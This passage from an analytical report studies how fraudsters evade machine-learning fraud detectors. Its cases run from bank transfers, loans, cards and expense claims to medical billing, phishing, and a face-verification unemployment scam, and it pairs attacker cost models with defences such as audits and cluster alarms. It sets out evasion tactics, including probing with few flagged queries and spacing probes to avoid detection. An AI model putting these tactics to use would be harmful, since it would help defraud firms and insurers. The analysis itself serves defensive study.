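*Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested what an attacker could achieve under these restrictions. The researchers had about a million real transfers from one banking group, covering parts of 2012–13 and 2014–15. The data contained no known frauds, so they worked with experts to create artificial ones.

The imagined attacker has malware on a customer's device and can read a month of the customer's transfers, 18 on average. The recipient's account is fixed because the money has to reach the attacker, so the attacker can change only the amount and time of each transfer. The attacker trains a substitute detector on an old set of transfers, uses it to score possible frauds and sends only those it classifies as legitimate. In the three versions of the attack, the attacker tried to make 20 transfers of €2,500,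 ten of €10,000 or five of €15,000 per victim.

For each detector, the table compares the share of ordinary artificial frauds it missed in validation with the share of crafted frauds it missed when the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Crafted frauds missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 3.8% | 60–63% |
| XGBoost (trees that correct earlier trees) | 6.4% | 80–87% |
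| Active learning (updated with analysts' decisions) | 10.3% | 54–84% |
| Neural network | 13.3% | 85–89% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 53.8% | 98–100% |
| Banksealer (the bank's existing system) | 88.5% | 75–95% |

The comparison is rough because the two sets of frauds had different amounts and timings. Still, the attack made a large difference to the random forest and almost none to Banksealer, which missed most frauds even without it. A high evasion rate can therefore mean that the detector was already poor.

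Surprisingly, attackers who had the bank's training data, or knew how it calculated its features, did about as well as those who had neither. The paper's abstract gives an evasion rate of 60% to 100%, but the lowest rate was 45%, when an attacker with the training data targeted the active learning system.

Full knowledge raised the rate to 100% because the attacker could test each transfer on an exact copy of the detector and send only the ones that passed. This made the theft safer but not always larger. With transfers of €15,000, the fully informed attacker stole €7.7 million from the customers of a bank that used the random forest. The attacker who knew nothing about the detector stole €8.1 million by sending more transfers and accepting that the bank would stop some.

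Those stopped transfers matter to a thief who wants to avoid arrest. The random forest missed about 60% of individual crafted frauds, but it detected the attack on 93% of victims when the thief planned 20 transfers per victim, and on 68% when the thief planned five. Carminati and colleagues concluded that the method would be very inconvenient for a real criminal facing such a detector.

Two of the three standard methods tried from image research fooled a neural network 98% and 99% of the time, but only 16% of the altered records also fooled a random forest. Even these figures assume an insider who can write features such as "average transfer this month" directly into the bank's system. A customer can only make transfers, from which the bank calculates the average.

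One obstacle, getting access to the history, would be much lower in expense fraud. The bank thief needs malware to read the victim's history, but an employee who files false claims already knows their own history and which of their claims the firm has paid.

### Loan applications and a live system

Cartella and colleagues at Sony attacked a model trained on a public set of 1,000 German loan applications, 300 of which were classed as bad risks. They treated the bad risks as frauds and tried to alter the 82 applications in their test set that the model had correctly rejected, so that it would accept them.

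The standard attack tools failed every time because they stopped once the risk fell below 50%, while this model rejected everything above 19.2%. Once the researchers supplied the right threshold, all three methods succeeded on all 82 applications. The methods still succeeded when the researchers ruled out impossible values and barred changes to age, credit history, personal status and guarantors.

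They also made the attacks less visible to a loan officer by penalising changes to the ten fields they expected people to check. With one method, this reduced changes to those fields from 592 to 214 across all the applications.

The 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack counted as successful if the model accepted the altered application, however many editable fields had changed. In one case, changing only the status of the applicant's current account cut the predicted risk from 27.5% to 12.7%. An applicant could get the same result by lying about the account, and a bank could detect the lie by checking its records or asking for a statement.

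The more relevant result comes from an unnamed fraud detection system in commercial use. The researchers built a substitute model, used it to alter 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted those to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six, or 13.6%, without human review. With so few attempts, the long-run acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. The researchers also assumed that the attacker has the training data, which an outsider normally wouldn't.

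At the invented firm, an attacker needs a success rate of about 24% to break even, given the illustrative costs. At a success rate of 13.6%, each altered claim would lose the attacker $10.68 on average. The attack could still be profitable if the gain were larger or if being stopped cost nothing. These results predate language-model approvers, so they are weak evidence of how often the same methods would fool a current product.

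### Learning from blocked cards

More recent work does not need a substitute model. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards, to attack credit card fraud detectors. The program chooses values for the features it controls, submits a transaction and receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts it and 0 if not. It then adjusts its choices for the next transaction. It needs no past transactions and has no access to the values of some features.

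Each card may be blocked after a failure, so the researchers measured success over all the frauds attempted, including the program's early failures. The results below are for artificial card data in which the features kept their ordinary meanings.

| Detector | Features the attacker controls | Success over first 300 frauds | Success over first 4,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All | 15% | 75% |
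| Random forest | Transaction only, no history | 24% | 28% |
| Neural network | All | 72% | 89% |
| Neural network | Transaction only, no history | 80% | 97% |

Before the attack, the two models missed almost the same share of frauds in testing, 18% for the random forest and 19% for the neural network. These results therefore didn't show how differently the models would respond to an attacker. The random forest held up well when the attacker couldn't control the features based on the customer's and terminal's history. The neural network did badly whether or not the attacker could control those features.

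On a widely used set of real European card transactions from 2013, the attack did better against the random forest. It succeeded 64% of the time across 4,000 frauds, even when the attacker controlled only a quarter of the features. But the data's publisher had scrambled the features to protect customers, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. A real fraudster can't choose which features to control, and the features based on history may be the most informative.

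The experiments favored the attacker in other ways. The attacker received each verdict immediately, the detector never changed, and half of the data consisted of frauds. Lunghi and colleagues say the program is not ready for use against a real system, which might limit how often transactions can be made or include features that are categories instead of numbers.

The number of failures is also a problem for the attacker. A success rate of 15% over the first 300 attempts means 255 blocked transactions, perhaps with a lost card each time. A criminal group with thousands of stolen cards might accept that, but an employee with 255 refused expense claims would have been questioned long before the program had learned anything useful.

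### What each refusal costs

Debenedetti and colleagues proposed that researchers count these failures separately. Most earlier work had compared attacks by their total number of queries, as if each one cost the same. Their formula is

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. On a social network, c₀ is close to zero because users can upload thousands of harmless pictures. A flagged picture can lead to the loss of the account.

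Researchers found that existing attacks on image classifiers had between 50% and 84% of their queries flagged, because the attacks kept testing points on both sides of the line between acceptance and refusal. They then redesigned the attacks using an old puzzle, in which someone with a single egg has to find the highest floor from which it can fall without breaking. The only safe method is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time, which takes many drops but breaks only one egg. In the same way, an attack can approach the line from the accepted side and stop at the first refusal.

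A commercial detector of adult images flagged 172 of the original attack's 225 queries and 79 of the redesigned attack's 311. Facebook restricts an account for one day when it reaches seven flagged pictures. With that limit per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25.

These numbers come from images and may be quite wrong for receipts, but they illustrate the costs. At the invented firm's values of $5 per claim and $20 per refusal, the original attack would cost 225 × 5 + 172 × 20 = $4,565, and the redesigned one 311 × 5 + 79 × 20 = $3,135. An altered $150 claim that is certain to pass earns an expected $80, so the attacker would need about 40 of them to recover the cost of the cheaper search, ignoring any claims paid during the search.

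If being stopped costs nothing, the original attack costs only $1,125 and the redesigned one $1,555, so the attacker no longer has a reason to be careful. A limit on refusals would give the attacker one. Under the earlier example's limit of three a month, an attacker who never risks more than two would need over three years to get through 79 refusals. The limit would constrain a fraudster less if they could open new supplier accounts, because each account starts with no refusals.

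Probes can also be detected even when they are accepted. Eykholt and colleagues tested simple detectors that compared each new image with the last 50 and raised an alarm if two were suspiciously similar. In 51 to 94 of 100 trials, depending on the detector, the model and the attack, the alarm came before the attacker succeeded. An attacker could avoid detection almost every time by submitting more than 35 harmless images between probes. An employee who files ten claims a month could then submit only about one probe every three and a half months. The detectors might work less well on expenses, though, because an honest employee who buys the same lunch every day also submits a series of nearly identical claims.

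All these searches depend on the attacker learning the classifier's verdict, which payment systems often reveal late or not at all. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues point out that a bank may let a card transaction through and block the card days later, after an investigator reviews it. By then, the thief may have counted that transaction as a success and based the next attempts on it. The bank may also have retrained its detector on newer data, so some of what the thief learned no longer applies.

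An expense claimant has a similar difficulty. The invented firm pays all 19,800 legitimate claims a month, including 2,860 that its model sends to reviewers. If it pays reviewed and automatically approved claims in the same weekly run and doesn't disclose whether the model or a reviewer approved each one, an employee who submits a harmless claim as a test cannot tell whether the model accepted it. An app that displays "approved automatically" two seconds after the upload reveals the model's decision, and one that lists the reasons for a refusal also indicates which feature to change.

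## Why a false claim in valid form is often easier

In each search in the previous section, the attacker starts with a claim that the classifier would stop and looks for a version that it would approve. Many dishonest claimants can skip the search. Some notice that the firm already pays a certain kind of false claim and file more of them. Others, like the employee who took a brother to dinner, submit a valid claim that is not legitimate.

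### Repeating a mistake the model already makes

Most image research assumes an attacker who has to make changes that nobody can see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real attackers under that constraint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and found no convincing example. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep it watchable, but the viewers want the stream to stay up and will put up with odd cropping. A spammer can write any message that still carries the advertisement. An expense claimant is about as free, because the claim has to ask for money and look ordinary but doesn't have to resemble any particular original.

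In the simplest attack in the paper, the "test set attack", the attacker submits an ordinary, unaltered input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. The success rate is just the model's usual error rate on such inputs. At the invented firm, the model misses 30% of illegitimate claims, so somebody who files five unrelated false claims has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one paid.

A claimant can also learn from a paid claim what to file next. In the earlier example of crude and careful claims, the model stopped all the crude ones but passed 60 of the 80 careful ones. A claimant who learns to file only careful claims raises the chance of success from 30% to 75%. With the first section's values, the expected profit on a $150 claim rises from $6.50 to $53.75.

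*Security Theater* (2018) describes the same behaviour as exploring and then exploiting. The attacker uses a limited number of probes, learns only whether each is accepted or rejected, and then starts a campaign based on what worked. This attacker knows which features the system uses, but not the type of classifier or its training data. An employee can guess many of the features from the expense form.

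Attackers can quickly find an input that fools a model when nothing has to stay hidden. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples from Twitter users who had fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, with objects including a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The researchers also drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and tested them on a model with the best record of resisting small changes. It took a median of six attempts before the model made an error.

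Training a model to resist small changes can make it easier to get a false claim in valid form past it, because many such defences raise the error rate on ordinary inputs. Suppose a hardened version of the invented firm's model missed 35% of ordinary false claims instead of 30%. The firm would pay ten more of them a month, at a cost of $1,500, so the hardened model would have to stop more than ten altered claims a month to be worth using. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a comparison of image classifiers in which one hardened model beat the undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. By comparison, illegitimate claims of every kind make up 1% of the total at the invented firm.

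Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the total number of errors matters less for security than whether an error is easy to find, occurs in many models and can be repeated reliably. His point about repetition applies to payment fraud. If the 60 claims that the firm wrongly pays each month have nothing in common, each was a lucky guess, but if 40 of them belong to one type, anybody who notices can file another claim of that type.

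### Opportunistic adversaries

Hido and Tatsubori, two IBM researchers in Tokyo, had already applied this idea to automated business decisions in *Opportunistic Adversaries* (2012). Their premise is that firms accept an imperfect classifier because it saves more in labour than it loses through rare mistakes. An opportunistic adversary notices a profitable mistake, works out at reasonable cost how to produce similar inputs, and sends them to a system whose owner is unaware of the problem. The mistakes are then no longer rare, and the losses can exceed the savings.

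The invented firm's monthly saving of $34,000 exceeds its losses by $25,000. Another 167 false claims at $150 each would eliminate that difference, and they would be less than 1% of the 17,000 claims the firm already pays automatically.

The attack works only if the claimant can see the verdict, the mistake is worth money, other people can produce similar claims, and the firm keeps trusting the model. IBM's patent application *Information Identification Method, Program Product, and System*, which names the same two researchers as inventors, describes how this could happen with insurance claims or applications for loans and credit cards. A model trained on past applications labeled by experts later accepts an application that it should have rejected. A malicious person finds the case by chance, works out which answers mattered, and sells a manual on getting weak insurance claims accepted.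 Buyers can then exploit the mistake without having to find it themselves.

The application also describes a way to detect the buyers. The system first sorts the accepted claims in the training data into groups of similar claims. It then records how common each group was in different periods, does the same for recent claims, and raises an alarm if a group has grown sharply. The score for a group is

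P / (E × (V + 1))

where P is the group's share of recent claims, E is its average share in the training data and V is the variance of that share. An alarm leads a person to examine the group. If the claims turn out to be an attack, the firm can reject similar ones for the time being and correct the model later.

Suppose 170 of the firm's 17,000 approved claims, or 1%, normally belong to one group, and buyers of a manual add 167 more. The group's share rises to 1.96%, and its score roughly doubles. If the same 167 claims are added to a group that normally contains 3,400, its share rises only from 20% to 20.8%, and its score rises from 1 to 1.04. No sensible threshold would flag that increase, so a manual that imitates the most common kind of claim is much harder to detect than one that imitates an unusual kind.

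Ordinary business can also set off false alarms. A sales conference produces a burst of similar dinners, and the V in the formula barely allows for such swings because the variance of a small share is close to zero. The application suggests other calculations for patterns that repeat over time. Hido and Tatsubori reported that their method was more accurate than methods that detect unusual individual cases or sudden changes in the data as a whole. The method suits an attack by many people who copy one another, but a false claim that was as common in the training data as it is now, such as one family dinner per employee per year, would not change the score.

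### Lying to a model that reads the claim correctly

The classifier made no error on the claim for the dinner with the brother. The claim was false because of a fact that was not among the classifier's input features, and no improvement to the classifier can make up for the missing fact.

To prove it, let x stand for everything the system captures about a claim, including the employee's history and any outside records. Let a(x) be the probability that the classifier pays a claim with those features, which is 0 or 1 unless the decision is partly random. The classifier has only x to go on, so a(x) is the same whether the claim is true or false. If true and false claims have the same features in the same proportions, averaging a(x) over each kind gives

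P(pay | true) = P(pay | false)

A firm that pays 95% of true claims will therefore pay 95% of the false ones. This holds whatever the classifier's type, size or training data.

Suppose the invented firm receives 1,000 claims a month for client dinners at $150 each. Of these, 990 are true and ten are false, and the two groups have the same features. If the firm pays them all, it loses $1,500 to false claims. If it refuses half at random, it can expect to avoid $750 of that loss but also to refuse 495 true claims. Sending all 1,000 to reviewers at three minutes each would cost $2,000, and reviewers who see only the same photograph and the same note would do no better than the model.

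True and false claims usually differ a little. Let D be the largest difference between the share of true claims and the share of false claims that fall within any one set of feature values. Statisticians call this the total variation distance. The claims that a classifier pays form one such set, so

P(pay | true) − P(pay | false) ≤ D

If D is 0.1 and the firm wants to pay 95% of true claims automatically, it will also pay at least 85% of the false ones. Better training can bring a model closer to this limit but not past it.

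Resistance to small changes doesn't help either, because the claimant has not changed anything. A robust model gives the same verdict for every input close to the original. If a developer proves that a $10 difference in the amount can't change the verdict, and the model approves an honest claim for a $150 dinner, it must also approve an otherwise identical claim for $160, whether or not that claim is true.

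Only new information can separate the two kinds of claim. More analysis of the same photograph helps only if the earlier software discarded something useful, such as traces of editing, and a genuine receipt from a family dinner has no such traces. A field for the guest's name doesn't help by itself, because a liar can fill it in too. But it gives the firm someone to call, and that person's answer is new information. An independent record helps only if it bears on the disputed fact, which the card issuer's feed does not.

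The argument is weaker against repeated lies. An employee's past claims are part of x, so someone who used to claim three client dinners a month and now claims eleven no longer looks like an honest colleague. The limit applies in full only to a liar who stays within the normal range of honest claims, who might add one family dinner a month, costing the firm $1,800 a year. Even if the classifier can't stop that, it can make larger thefts harder.

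### What each method costs

An attacker who could lie instead needs a reason to spend money on perturbation. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides the attacker's spending into initial and ongoing costs. Initial costs include researching the target, collecting data, training a substitute model and acquiring the skill to use it. The attacker bears some of them even if no attack takes place. Ongoing costs, such as the computation needed to find a perturbation, arise with each attack.

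Suppose a false claim costs $1 to prepare and pays $90 if it passes. For simplicity, assume that nobody exposes a paid claim (q = 0) and that a stopped claim costs the attacker nothing more (S = 0). A plain false claim that passes 95% of the time then earns 0.95 × 90 − 1 = $84.50 on average. A claim altered by adversarial perturbation passes 99% of the time and earns 0.99 × 90 − 1 = $88.10, but the method costs $5,000 to develop. The alteration adds $3.60 per claim, so the attacker has to file at least 1,389 claims for it to be the better choice.

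In general, the number of claims needed is

n = K / ((p_altered − p_plain) × G)

where K is the initial cost, G is the gain from a paid claim, and the two values of p are the chances of success. The formula assumes that the cost per claim is the same for both methods. The next table changes only the success rate of plain false claims.

| Plain false claims that pass | Extra profit per altered claim | Claims needed to recover $5,000 | Time at ten claims a month |
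|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $3.60 | 1,389 | 11.6 years |
| 75% | $21.60 | 232 | 1.9 years |
| 50% | $44.10 | 114 | 11 months |
| 5% | $84.60 | 60 | 6 months |

The better method for the attacker therefore depends on how well the firm already stops ordinary fraud. If 95% of plain lies get through, neither perturbation nor a defence against it is worth the money. If better ordinary checks cut that to 5%, an attacker who spends the same $5,000 on perturbation recovers it within six months.

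When each claim is larger, the attacker needs fewer of them before the preparation pays off. In the first row, the attacker has to request about $125,000 in total, whether through 1,389 dinners or 25 invoices of $5,000 each. In the last row, the total is about $5,300.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the 99% favors the attacker. The live commercial system in the previous section accepted only 13.6% of altered transactions. With the first section's penalties restored (a 10% chance of exposure, a $500 sanction and a $20 cost for each stopped claim), a plain lie that passes 5% of the time loses $18.45 on average, so an attacker who doesn't alter claims would do better to file no false ones. An altered claim would still earn $29.49, so the attacker would recover the $5,000 after 170 claims.

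The chance of exposure may differ between the two methods, and a small difference is enough to reverse the ranking. With a $500 sanction, the altered claim loses its $3.60 advantage if it is 0.6 percentage points more likely than the plain lie to be discovered after payment. A doctored file is evidence of intent, while an employee who entered "client" instead of "brother" can claim to have picked the wrong item from a menu.

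### Changing the facts to suit the classifier

People can also change what is true about themselves to get a better verdict. Strategic classification studies how to design classifiers when people respond this way. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success. If the school uses this number for admissions, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper defines gaming as methods that give a person an unintended advantage "while not dishonest or against the rules".

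The model is a game in which one player, the Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, the Contestant, sees it and may change its original features x to new features y at a cost c(x, y). The Jury wants to classify the original features correctly, while the Contestant wants to be accepted at the lowest cost. If costs and benefits are measured in dollars, a Contestant who would be rejected at x will move to an accepted y if the move costs less than acceptance is worth.

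A Jury that knows what it costs applicants to change their features can allow for those changes. Suppose that books cost $5 each, that admission is worth $500 to any family, and that the school wants families with more than 50 books. If it requires 51 books, families with none will buy enough to get in. If it requires 150, a family with 51 can buy the rest for $495, while a family with 50 would have to spend $500, as much as admission is worth, and gain nothing. The school then admits the families it wanted, although many of them have had to buy up to 99 useless books.

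Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for designing such classifiers when the costs have a fairly simple structure. For costs in general, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by showing that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can always find even a local optimum, meaning a classifier that no small change would improve.

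Raising the threshold works in the school example because a family with few books has to spend more to reach it than a family with many. This doesn't work for expense claims, because typing "client" takes the same effort whether the guest was a client or a brother. If a feature takes no effort to fake, no threshold on it can separate honest people from liars. The model's designer would have to ignore the note, which would also hurt the employees who really did take clients to dinner.

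Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show that a firm can keep using such a feature if it also checks some of the answers. In their example, a loan applicant falls one point short. Earning a genuine credential costs 0.6 units, exaggerating income costs 0.3 and exaggerating assets costs 0.2. Someone caught faking ends up 2 units worse off than someone accepted. If audits catch 5% of fakes, the risk adds 0.1 to the cost of faking, so exaggerating assets still costs the least, at 0.3 in total. If audits catch 40%, with the same classifier and the same initial costs of faking, the risk adds 0.8. Exaggerating income then costs 1.1 and exaggerating assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

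An employee who ate with a brother has no honest way to get the $90, so an audit can only persuade that person not to claim. If the claim is certain to pass, lying stops being profitable once

q × (G + F) ≥ G − C

With a $500 sanction, the chance of exposure has to be at least 89/590, or 15.1%. If the firm only asks for its money back, F is zero and the required chance rises to 98.9%. A $5,000 sanction would lower it to 1.7%. The dishonest employee faces the same expected loss in each case, but an honest employee whom the firm wrongly accuses would suffer ten times as much with a $5,000 sanction as with a $500 one.

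Ebrahimi and Franceschetti take this harm into account and conclude that the best level of auditing for society is the one that just deters faking, because further checks produce more false accusations and no more honesty. A firm that isn't harmed by false accusations would prefer severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who cares about everyone would prefer lighter penalties and more checks. The main result assumes that people know the audit rate before they act. Employees who underestimate the rate will keep lying even if it is high enough to deter someone who knows it.

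### Favourable codes in medical billing

To bill an insurer, American doctors and hospitals record each visit with standard codes for the diagnosis and treatment. The insurer pays according to the codes and uses software to look for signs of fraud. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* that providers have long shaped these records to influence payment. Upcoding, which means billing for a related but more expensive service than the one performed, was already widespread.

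*Fourteen years of manifestations and factors of health insurance fraud, 2006–2020*, a research review, gives examples of false claims that used valid codes. One patient received only a tetanus booster, but the bill described an office visit for a medical problem and gave a diagnosis of back pain, which the patient denied having. In another case, a provider billed a visit before a planned vasectomy at level 5, which requires a full history, a comprehensive examination and highly complex decisions. The medical record did not contain a blood pressure reading and at best supported level 1. Exposing these claims took the patient's own account or the medical record.

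Other choices of code are harder to judge. Finlayson and colleagues cite website advice from the Endocrine Society, a professional body, about patients with both obesity and metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood pressure. Insurers were likely to refuse a claim that combined the two codes, so the society recommended billing for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome. A doctor who follows this advice leaves out a true diagnosis and replaces it with other true ones.

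Under the definitions used here, such a claim is legitimate if the patient has the conditions and the insurer owes the money for treating them. But the doctor has still chosen the codes with the classifier's output in mind, as an attacker would. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that software could search for the combinations of codes that bring the highest payment or the lowest risk of refusal. Every code in the result might be true, even though the same kind of search is used to find adversarial perturbations. Whether the claim is honest depends only on the insurer's rules and the patient's needs, so a fraud detector that receives only the codes can't distinguish a doctor who wants to get a patient treated from one who wants a higher fee.

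As of 2019, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no advanced adversarial attacks in health care, although they described medical fraud as a $250 billion industry. This fits the idea that people prefer an easy lie while it still works. But the evidence is limited, because a successful adversarial attack would leave few signs.

### When altering the input pays

The same paper describes how the preference could change. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a classifier finds signs of melanoma, a skin cancer, in a photograph. At first, a dishonest dermatologist could submit a picture of another patient's cancer. The insurer could respond by checking that each photograph comes from the right patient and that nobody has submitted it before. Swapped pictures would then stop working, and the dermatologist's next option would be to alter the real patient's photograph.

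Perturbation has an advantage here because the picture itself shows that the mole is harmless, and no typed note can change that. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) tested such alterations on classifiers for skin photographs, chest X-rays and images of the retina. An attacker with a copy of the model could reduce its accuracy to zero on all three. When the attacker had only a separately trained model of the same design, the target classifiers' accuracy fell from between 88% and 95% on unaltered images to 37.9% on skin, 15.1% on X-rays and 0.01% on retinas.

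One alteration may also work for many claims. The researchers computed a visible patch that could be added to any picture to push the classifier towards a chosen diagnosis. Even when they developed the patch on a separate model, it reduced the target classifiers' accuracy to less than 10%. With a comparison patch made from an ordinary medical image, accuracy was between 67% and 92%. If such a method costs $5,000 to develop and a fraud ring uses it for 10,000 claims, it adds 50 cents to each claim, less than the $3.60 that the alteration adds in the example above. But an insurer that finds the patch once can search for it in every other image.

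Later human review can undo the advantage. Some researchers had suggested that criminals might alter a cheque so that a bank's software would read a larger amount than the one written on it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the bank would reverse the payment sooner if a teller compared the cheque's image with the transaction, so old-fashioned forgery might be more attractive. In the profit formula, the altered cheque has both a high p and a high q. Perturbation works better where only a machine will examine the document, or where a human reviewer can't tell what the right answer was. Reviewers often can't tell with medical images, since even specialists disagree about borderline cases. A dermatologist who altered only those would be very hard to catch by human review.

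It also has an advantage when the model makes almost no ordinary mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues cite their earlier experiments on an artificial dataset, in which an attacker could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs wrong. Someone submitting unaltered inputs would need about 100 million attempts to find an error. No expense system has an error rate nearly that low on false claims. The invented firm's model misses three in ten, so someone can easily get a false claim through by trying again.

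## How attackers have got through in recorded cases

If lying usually takes less effort than computing a perturbation, records of real attacks should contain many crude tricks and few computed ones. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are weak evidence because a journalist reporting a fraud may use neither term, so the researchers also examined cases that a leading security company's detector could not decide.

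### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates the login page of a bank or other company to steal passwords. The security company's detector examines a picture of the page, much as an expense system examines a picture of a receipt. Separate image classifiers identify logos, compare the page with others and look for login forms. The system blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to analysts.

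The researchers restricted their search to the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often in July 2022. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs that month and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers went through the screenshots looking for possible adversarial examples, and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600. The screenshots they discarded just looked unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

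| Trick | Pages, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Overlapping or repeated forms and images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Most of these tricks require only an image editor. Blurring, cropping and stretching stop OCR software from reading the company's name, and phishers have used such methods for decades.

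Making text hard for software to read would help an expense claimant less than a phisher. A phisher gains if the software can't read the name on the page, but a claimant needs the software to read the total, and a blurred receipt would probably go to a reviewer.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove how attackers had made these pages, and that only the attackers could say for certain. An attacker could have guessed that a blurred logo would work, or run a program that tried different amounts of blur until one did, and the screenshot would look the same. They have published all 100 screenshots, so others can at least check how they classified the tricks.

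A more important limitation is that the sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. If a perturbation had made the detector confident that a page was harmless, no analyst would have seen that page. The study is therefore good evidence that attackers use low-effort tricks and that these sometimes confuse a commercial detector, but much weaker evidence that attackers don't use high-effort ones.

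### A contest that counted the wrong cost

The same researchers obtained data from a 2021 contest in which people tried to evade phishing detectors. Contestants had to alter the code of ten phishing pages without changing how the pages looked. Seven detectors returned a phishing probability for every page submitted, and a probability below 0.1 counted as a successful evasion. The organisers ranked contestants by their number of successful evasions and broke ties in favour of those who had made fewer queries.

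Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used 47% fewer queries than the third-placed contestant but spent more time. They were two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky who made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. That is 84 person-days against 12, or seven times as many (the paper gives the increase as eightfold).

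Suppose a day's work is worth $200 and each query costs $5, the same as preparing a claim at the invented firm. The winning attack then costs 320 × 5 + 84 × 200 = $18,400, and the third-placed one costs 608 × 5 + 12 × 200 = $5,440. These totals are certainly too high, because nobody knows how many hours the contestants worked each day, and the winners waited to see how their rivals did. Still, ranking attacks by total cost can easily reverse their ranking by queries.

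The contest is a poor guide to which methods criminals prefer. The winners had planned to train a substitute model, which takes many queries, but gave up the idea when they saw that the leader had made only a few hundred. They then relied on their knowledge of web pages because the scoring rewarded that approach. The fourth-placed team apparently automated its search, so its 9,982 queries probably took little human effort, and its method may have been the easiest where the number of queries doesn't matter. The contestants also received exact scores and faced no penalty when a page failed, which are much easier conditions than attackers face in most payment systems.

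### Phishing since 2022

*Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) counted ten ways of disguising the body of an email in 386 verified phishing messages and compared them with the scores that a spam filter gave. Messages that put their text inside an image or used Base64 encoding (a standard way of writing data as a string of ordinary characters) tended to evade the filter better, while those with faulty web code tended to get higher spam scores. The sample is small, and the results come from one configuration of one filter. The statistical model accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

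Some attackers keep the phishing page from reaching the classifier. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits, which are ready-made packages for building and running phishing sites. It looked at features such as fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor's device, and cloaking, which shows a harmless page to visitors that look like security scanners. A detector that receives only the harmless page classifies it correctly and misses the phishing page.

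Kit sellers also spread development costs over many buyers. If a method of altering receipts worked reliably against a popular expense product, fraudsters might buy it the same way, and the $5,000 in the earlier example would come to $5 each for 1,000 buyers.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) analysed the largest recent collection, 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026. The attackers used many themes but mostly wanted recipients to visit a phishing site. They also placed persuasive material in attached images, PDFs and calendar invitations, which earlier research on the text of emails had overlooked. These studies are fairly good evidence that simple tricks remained common into 2026. However, they cover messages and websites, whereas an attack on a payment system is easier to follow in court documents, which also record the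 money involved.

### One face on many driver's licences

California's Employment Development Department (EDD) pays the state's unemployment benefits. Since October 2020 it has used a private company, ID.me, to verify the identity of people who claim online. According to MITRE, ID.me's system reads a photograph of an identity document, checks whether the document is authentic, and uses face recognition to compare the picture on it with a selfie.

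Eric Jaklitsch, of Elizabeth, New Jersey, bought or collected stolen names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web. He obtained forged driver's licences with the victims' details and a photograph of himself in a wig, then uploaded each licence with a matching selfie. EDD approved many of the claims, Bank of America mailed debit cards loaded with the benefits, and he withdrew the money at cash machines.

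The face check worked as designed. It compared the selfie with the photo on the licence, and both showed Jaklitsch, who had put his own face on the forged documents. The Shanghai group had to animate other people's photographs. *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* (Weiss, 2022) makes the same point about the face check and attributes the fraud to the system's acceptance of forged licences and its failure to detect one face appearing under dozens of names.

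Comparing a selfie with one licence could not show that a man in a curly wig had already applied as somebody else. That would have required comparing it with every earlier selfie. Each claim could look acceptable on its own, and most of the evidence against it was in the other claims. Frank on Fraud, a blog by a fraud specialist, reports that the man reused phone numbers and had cards sent to one New Jersey apartment while claiming to live in California. Bank records in the affidavit showed at least 18 cards going to that apartment in nine different names.

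#### From 78 claims to 180

Totals for the case differ widely depending on when the account was published. The Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* (2022) quotes the affidavit supporting the December 2021 criminal complaint. The later figures come from *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, a May 2023 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California.

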